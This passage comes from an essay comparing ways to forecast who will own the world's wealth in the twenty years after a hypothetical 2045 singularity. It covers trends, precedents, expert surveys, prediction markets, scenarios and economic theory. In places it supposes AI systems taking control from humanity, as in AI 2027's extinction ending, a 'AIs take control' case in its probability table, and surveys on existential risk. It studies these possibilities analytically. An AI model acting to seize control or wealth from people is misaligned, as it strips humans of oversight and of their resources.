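| General knowledge test score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Reading test score | 20.1% | 43.5% |

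The experts came closer on all four, but they also underestimated AI's progress. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast had a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible. Both groups expected too little of AI but too much of other technologies, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the questions that had come due, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts.

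Four results in one fast-moving field are a small sample, and the errors are likely to be correlated. If one new training method raises scores on every test, a forecaster who did not expect it will be wrong four times. But forecasters' low estimate for the Millennium Problems suggests that they have kept making the same mistake. These forecasts covered only a few months or years. The traits that make people good at forecasting politics, including respect for the status quo, may have made these forecasts less accurate.

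Correcting for this by expecting everything to happen sooner would be risky. The direction of the error has already changed once since Simon's day, and a forecaster can't tell from past scores when it will change again. Enhanced people could compare many more forecasts with results, so they might notice sooner that a method had stopped working, but they would still have to see it fail a few times first.

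### When the trend breaks

Nearly all these records come from periods when the most important trends continued. Tetlock and colleagues had no 1988 forecasts about borders, and by 1997 the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up, so their forecasters never had to predict the largest changes to the map of Europe since the 1940s.

The study does, however, calculate how an unexpected catastrophe would have changed the scores. In 1997 nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and generalists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in that time, the specialists would have scored worse on the questions about it, averaging 0.85 to the generalists' 0.73. A forecaster who earns a good record by dismissing remote dangers will do worse than other people when one of them happens. This is a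 serious problem for someone choosing whose forecasts to trust just before a singularity, because the best records would come from the years before it.

The Industrial Revolution is the closest thing in recorded history to the kind of break Vinge described, but nobody has a scored set of forecasts from before it. The economic historian E. A. Wrigley argued that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who were among the best-informed people of their time, failed to foresee it and that their theories ruled it out. In their day, food, timber, wool and fodder for horses all came from the land. They thought an economy could grow for a while, but that as people began using poorer land, each extra worker would add less, until growth stopped and wages fell back. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines first went into commercial use. He was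 right about economies that depend on what the land grows, but coal provided energy without taking up fields.

Extending the trend would not have given an accurate forecast either. Output per person in Britain had been growing by perhaps 0.25% a year. At that rate it would have risen by 28% over the nineteenth century, but it more than doubled.

A few people did foresee some of the machines. In a poem of 1791, Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, wrote that steam would soon pull barges and drive fast carriages, and it was doing both within forty years. But people remember those lines because they came true, and nobody has counted the poets whose predictions failed. Darwin's lines also didn't describe what would happen to wages, cities or the balance of power.

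People who lived later in the Industrial Revolution had more evidence to work from, like the enhanced woman who forecasts in 2060 with twenty years of records. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons studied Britain's coal consumption. Output had been growing by about 3.5% a year and had reached 84 million tons in 1861. He calculated that at this rate Britain would need 2.6 billion tons in 1961. He argued that the mines could never supply that much, so growth would have to slow. It did, and British output in 1961 was below 200 million tons. But he also expected the country to fall behind as its coal became more expensive, and he thought petroleum was too scarce to replace it.

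## What each forecasting method could say about the period

Jevons extended the growth of coal output until it reached an impossible figure, and concluded that growth would have to slow. Anyone forecasting the decades after a singularity could do the same with other trends. They could also look for precedents, ask experts, watch betting markets, write scenarios or reason from economic theory. To compare these methods, we will assume that the singularity comes in 2045, as Kurzweil expects, and try to forecast the next twenty years. The test question is again whether humans will own most of the world's wealth in 2065.

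### Extending the trends

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster needs past measurements and a reason to think that whatever produced them will continue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human supervision, describes two of the most closely watched trends in AI. Since 2010, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50 percent success rate doubled about every seven months.

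Neither trend can continue until 2065. If the most expensive training run cost $1 billion in 2026 and developers spent two and a half times as much each year, by 2039 one run would cost as much as the world economy now produces in a year. METR estimated the task length for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at nearly five hours. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach about four million years by 2045, and nobody could name a software task that would take a person that long.

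Trends in test scores end even sooner, because scores can't pass 100%. AI's accuracy on one popular general knowledge test rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, so it had little further to rise however capable AI became.

The energy efficiency of computer chips could improve for longer. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s uses roughly a trillionth of a joule per operation. By Landauer's formula, an operation that erases 100 bits needs at least 2.9 × 10^−19 joules, so efficiency could double about 22 more times. If efficiency doubled every two years from 2025, engineers would reach that limit in about 2068. If progress became ten times as fast in 2045, they would reach it in 2047.

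On the test question, extrapolation predicts that humans will still own 100% of wealth in 2065, because AIs own nothing under present law and the human share has always been 100%. This could be right, but a series that has never changed contains no information about what would make it fall. A forecaster would learn more from a measure that has begun to change, such as the share of investments that AIs choose without human approval.

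AI could follow thousands of such series at once and notice sooner when one changed direction. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, extrapolation can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau that hasn't started yet, and a more intelligent forecaster working from a short series would still have only the same few data points.

### Three precedents, or four

The usual precedents for a singularity are the appearance of humans, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Vinge thought farming and the Industrial Revolution were poor precedents because the cleverest minds were no cleverer afterwards. He preferred the appearance of humans and the Cambrian explosion.

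The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating probabilities from very few cases. If something happened in s out of n past cases, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Humans owned most of the wealth after the transitions to both farming and industry. With two cases out of two, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance that they will still do so after a singularity. The estimate is lower if we instead count how often the group that was dominant before a transition kept most of the resources afterwards. Other animals lost the best land to humans, foragers lost it to farmers, and landed aristocrats eventually lost their lead to industrialists. That is zero cases out of three, so the rule gives 20%. If we add the Cambrian explosion, after which most of the older soft-bodied creatures were gone, the figure falls to 17%.

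The same history therefore supports anything from 17% to 75%, depending on which cases we count and how we describe them. Precedents are more useful for suggesting questions than for estimating probabilities. The Cambrian explosion led Vinge to ask whether the first new kinds of mind would stop others from developing. He also suggested that later minds might want ordinary humans around as an "all-purpose backup", since disasters can happen to anyone. Humans could serve that purpose without owning very much, though.

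Enhanced historians could learn more about each transition, and AIs could read every surviving tax record from the Industrial Revolution, but they would still have only three or four cases. Simulated societies could provide more cases if anyone could show that they behaved like real ones.

### Asking the experts

Researchers have repeatedly asked experts when AI will match or surpass people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panel members' forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI that does nearly all non-physical work better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming they did, the median date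 was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

AI Impacts, which surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, got an earlier date. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016 the date was 2061. But when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. Only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks people at the leading companies were probably under-represented.

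In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of a "weakly general" AI, which only has to pass a short list of tests, was September 2027. The middle half of the forecast ran from April 2026 to May 2031. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028.

All these dates are for the start of the period, and very few survey questions cover what comes next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports some exceptions from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Metaculus has two more. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is about the wait for superintelligence, and *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) is about the wait for a superintelligent "oracle" that answers questions.

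| Question | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will technology advance dramatically faster within 2 years of machines surpassing people at every task? | AI researchers, 2023 | 20% |
| The same, within 30 years | AI researchers, 2023 | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people at all jobs within 2 years of that point? | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years | AI researchers, 2023 | 60% |
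| How long from weakly general AI to superintelligence? | Metaculus users, 2025 | 30 months (middle half 8 to 120) |
| How long from weakly general AI to an oracle? | Metaculus users, 2025 | 22 months (middle half 5 to 159) |
| Will AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years be positive? | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 57.5% of them expect so |

If machines surpass people in 2045, the first two rows imply a roughly 60% to 70% chance that dramatically faster progress will have begun by 2065. Neither these surveys nor Metaculus's two questions covered who would own what by then.

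The researchers' answers about faster progress were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the date they gave for AI surpassing people moved 14 years closer. The more likely explanation seems to be that those years brought plenty of news about how fast AI was improving and almost none about the world after it surpasses people, though the researchers may instead have settled views about that world. In the same 2023 survey, 69% thought it likely that some leading AIs in 2043 would frequently surprise people.

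Experts' views also differ by where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All agreed that AI might improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical than the researchers at leading companies that this would cause explosive growth. The company researchers have seen more of the newest systems, but they also have a stronger incentive to believe in them.

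*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models from 33 developers one of AI Impacts' questions, about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The models' estimate of 10% matches the median that Portfolio reports for the researchers surveyed in 2024. The models learned from text that includes such surveys and the arguments about them, so their agreement with the researchers is weak evidence that either group is right.

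### Scores that arrive too late

Metaculus's question about superintelligence could stay open until 2200, and its question about the oracle until 2300. People in 2045 can't use a score that arrives in 2065 to decide whose forecasts to trust, and a score that late gives forecasters little reason to be honest.

One substitute is to pick people who do well on short-range questions. The best 2% of forecasters are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the rest of their group. If short-range and twenty-year accuracy have a correlation of 0.3, those people will be about 0.7 standard deviations better than average over twenty years. If the correlation is zero, choosing them achieves nothing. Nobody knows the correlation for a period like this one. Sarma and colleagues cite the discouraging finding that superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about the risks of AI after months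 of structured debate, so at least one of these skilled groups must be badly wrong.

Forecasters can also use short-range questions as signposts for long-range ones. Suppose a forecaster in 2045 gives even odds that humans will own most of the wealth in 2065. She thinks the chance that some major country will let AIs own land by 2048 is 20% if humans will own most of the wealth in 2065, and 50% if they won't. If no major country has done so by 2048, she should raise her estimate that humans will own most of the wealth to 62%. If one has, she should lower it to 29%. The land question is settled by 2048, but her 20% and 50% are long-range judgements that nobody can score until 2065.

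Researchers can also score forecasts in days instead of decades by paying forecasters for how well they predict what a separate group of good forecasters will say. This works if everyone expects the other group to get close to the truth. But a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely and expects the other group to say 30% earns the most by saying 30%.

Such questions are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. If everyone is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel will choose it is zero, not 30%. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank it for revising its report after readers noticed that the report had treated such answers as ordinary probabilities.

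Two other checks can be made without waiting to see what happens. First, forecasts should be consistent with each other. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the forecasts AI Impacts collected put the two 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and don't know why. Respondents may have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about what was feasible. In that survey, the date also depended on how people were asked. It was 17 years away for those who had to name a year and 34 for those who had to give probabilities for fixed years.

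Second, forecasts shouldn't keep drifting in the same direction, because anyone who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. Superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. Their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. One such move may be a response to news, but several in a row suggest forecasters are reacting too slowly. These checks can expose bad forecasts, but a forecast that passes them may still be wrong.

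AIs could run thousands of consistency checks on an enhanced forecaster's beliefs, and this may be the most dependable help they could give her. She would still have to wait until 2065 to learn whether her forecasts for that year were right.

### What a bet on 2065 is worth

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 60 cents, traders together seem to think the event has a 60% chance. That works for next month's election, but a trader who buys a contract on 2065 in 2045 can't use the money for twenty years. If r is the yearly return available elsewhere, then

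price = probability × (1 + r)^(−years).

If ordinary investments return 4% a year, a contract that has a 60% chance of paying $1 in 20 years is worth 27 cents today. If fast economic growth raised that return to 30%, the contract would be worth less than a third of a cent. Fast growth after a singularity would therefore make long-range market prices almost useless as forecasts.

An exchange could correct for this by also selling the opposite contract, which would be worth 18 cents at a 4% return, and dividing 27 by the sum of the two. Or it could pay interest on deposits. Neither solves a second problem, which is that money may be worth more in some futures than in others. Suppose traders think there is a 60% chance that humans will own most of the wealth, but expect a dollar to be worth five times as much to them if humans end up poor. They will pay extra for the contract that pays in that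 case. Even with no delay, the contract on human ownership would then cost

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 5) = 23 cents.

Someone reading the price as a probability would conclude that traders expected humans to lose. In the extreme case, a contract that pays if humanity dies out is worthless to a human buyer, however likely extinction is.

Sarma and colleagues add that so few people trade on distant events that a rich participant could move the price, and that people with shares in AI companies may want to. A contract also has to specify exactly which outcomes count, and "own" could mean something different by 2065. Enhanced traders would not remove these distortions, since an intelligent trader has good reason to discount a distant payment. AIs with no other use for their money might accept lower returns, but then the price would mostly reflect what the AIs believed.

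### A story with dates in it

A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. The best-known recent example is AI 2027, which a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't check the date could take the earlier story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

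In AI 2027, AIs take over all programming at the leading company early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. The story also contains many smaller predictions for 2025, which its creators checked in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). On the quantities they could measure, progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. For example, the story predicted a score of 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.

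The group then lengthened the rest of the timeline to match. The rapid phase was originally forecast to begin at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. Dividing 1.75 by 0.65 gives 2.7 years, which moves the beginning to late 2027. The same calculation puts the end in mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

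This is a sensible way to use a scenario, but the 65% is less reliable than it looks. It is the average result across several categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The creators also graded their own work, and judged most of their non-numerical predictions to be on schedule.

The grading tests the speed of events in 2025 and provides almost no evidence about what superintelligence would do. AI 2027 has two endings. In one, AIs wipe out humanity, and in the other, a small group of people stays in control. Every result from 2025 fits both equally well. A scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* has the same limitation. After two years, the scorer could mark some claims right or wrong, but the claims about the intelligence explosion and superintelligence were still "Pending".

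Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to check but less likely to be true. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. Readers often think a detailed scenario is more likely than a bare statement, because vivid details and reasons for each step make it more believable. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating scenarios as military planners do, as situations to prepare for whether or not they are the most likely. A scenario in which humans lose most of their property by 2065 could therefore be useful for planning even if it had only an 11% chance of being true.

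AIs could write ten thousand scenarios and compare them with the news each morning, so forecasters would notice sooner which were wrong. But scenarios written by similar AIs would probably leave out the same surprises.

### The economics of copied brains

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the fullest attempt to work out a post-singularity world from theory. He assumes that engineers will learn to emulate human brains before anyone builds other machines as capable as people, then applies ordinary economics and social science to a world full of these emulations, or "ems".

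The most important step is that competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running an em. Copying an em is cheap, so whenever an em earns more than its computer costs to run, somebody has a reason to make another copy. If the computer costs $1 an hour to run, wages will fall towards $1, even for work that used to pay $50.

It follows that employers would copy only the most productive workers, so most ems would descend from fewer than a thousand people. Ems would crowd into a few very dense cities, because long-distance signals would seem slow to such fast minds. A busy em would copy itself for an afternoon's task, then end the copy or retire it to a slower speed.

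Ordinary humans couldn't compete for work and would have to live off investments. Hanson expects those investments to make them rich while their share of total wealth shrinks. How fast it shrinks depends on small differences in returns. Suppose humans start with 90% of the wealth and the economy doubles every month, but their investments double only every five weeks. After one year, they would own about 30% of the wealth.

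The first criticism of the book is that its starting assumption looks unlikely, because most AI progress since 2016 has come from language models and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Bryan Caplan objects that people would select ems for obedience, so the ems would be much more docile than the humans Hanson's social science describes. Scott Alexander doubts that ems would stay human for long, since their owners could edit out whatever didn't help them work. Hanson, however, assumes that early ems would be too tangled for anyone to redesign much.

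The book also covers only a small part of the period. Hanson expects the age of ems to last perhaps a year or two of calendar time before something stranger replaces it. Even if he is right about everything, his forecast leaves out at least 18 of the 20 years.

Still, the argument about wages doesn't depend on brains, so it could hold even if the theory's starting assumption is wrong. It applies to any worker that owners can copy cheaply and that competes with others, including AIs based on language models.

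Better minds would help more with this method than with most others, because the work is to figure out what follows from an assumption. Hanson spent years on one assumption, and a team of AIs might work through fifty in a week. They would still need evidence to choose among the fifty. Someone forecasting in 2044 would have much more of it than Hanson had in 2016, because they could see which kinds of machine were closest to surpassing people.

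### Splitting the future into cases

A forecaster who can't choose one theory can give each of several futures a probability, estimate the answer within each, and add up the results:

P(answer) = sum of P(case) × P(answer given the case).

The cases must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so one of them has to be "something else". The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Case after a singularity in 2045 | Chance of the case | Chance that humans own most of the wealth in 2065 | Product |
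|---|---|---|---|
| AIs remain the property of people | 40% | 95% | 38.0% |
| AIs own property and compete with people | 25% | 40% | 10.0% |
| AIs take control | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Something else | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 56.5% |

Different methods can support different estimates. The 20% for AIs taking control is close to the 18% average that AI researchers gave for human extinction or a similar loss of power, though their question specified no date and didn't assume a singularity. The 40% for competition reflects how easily human investors could fall behind in a fast-growing economy. The last case gets 50% because nobody knows anything about it.

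In the table, moving ten points from the first case to the third lowers the total to 47.5%. Doubling the 5% in the third row instead raises the total by only one point. Two people who disagree about the total should therefore discuss whether AIs will take control before they discuss what the AIs would do with the property.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tying forecasts to decisions, and a table like this makes that easy. If a treaty against AI ownership moved 15 percentage points from the second case to the first, the total would rise to about 65%. A government could weigh that gain against the treaty's drawbacks.

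A forecast of 56.5% is of little use. Even if that probability is correct, its expected Brier score is 0.246, only slightly better than the 0.25 for Ana's 50% guess. By 2060, anyone who had followed the news would know which of the four cases had happened. If they used the probabilities in that case's row, they would expect a score of 0.126.

Before the singularity, an enhanced forecaster could divide the future into forty cases instead of four, and AIs could keep the numbers consistent. But extra cases help only if she can tell how likely they are, and each one adds two more probabilities that nobody can check for twenty years.

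### Where better minds would help

| Method | What it could say about 2045 to 2065 | Main weakness | Help from enhancement or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | When growth must slow, and slow-changing totals | Misses breaks, and some measures lose their meaning | Some: spots breaks sooner |
| Past transitions | Which kinds of change to consider | Three or four cases, and many ways to count them | Little: more detail but no more cases |
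| Expert surveys | A rough date for the start and how widely experts disagree | Few questions about what follows, and wording changes the answers | Some: more consistent answers |
| Prediction markets | Very little beyond a few years | Delay and unequal values of money distort prices | Little: clever traders discount too |
| Scenarios | Situations to prepare for, and early signs of them | A detailed story is probably false | Some: more stories, checked more often |
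| Economic theory | What would follow from a given kind of mind | Depends on the starting assumption | A lot in drawing consequences, little in choosing the assumption |
| Conditional forecasts | One probability, and what would change it | Nobody can check the inputs in time | Some: more cases and fewer contradictions |

The best method would change during the period. In 2044 a forecaster would have to rely mainly on theory and conditional forecasts, because no trend would yet include the new minds. By 2060 there would be fifteen years of figures on what AIs earned, bought and owned. If those figures had settled into a pattern, a forecaster who extended them in a straight line might predict 2065 more accurately than the best theorist could have in 2044.
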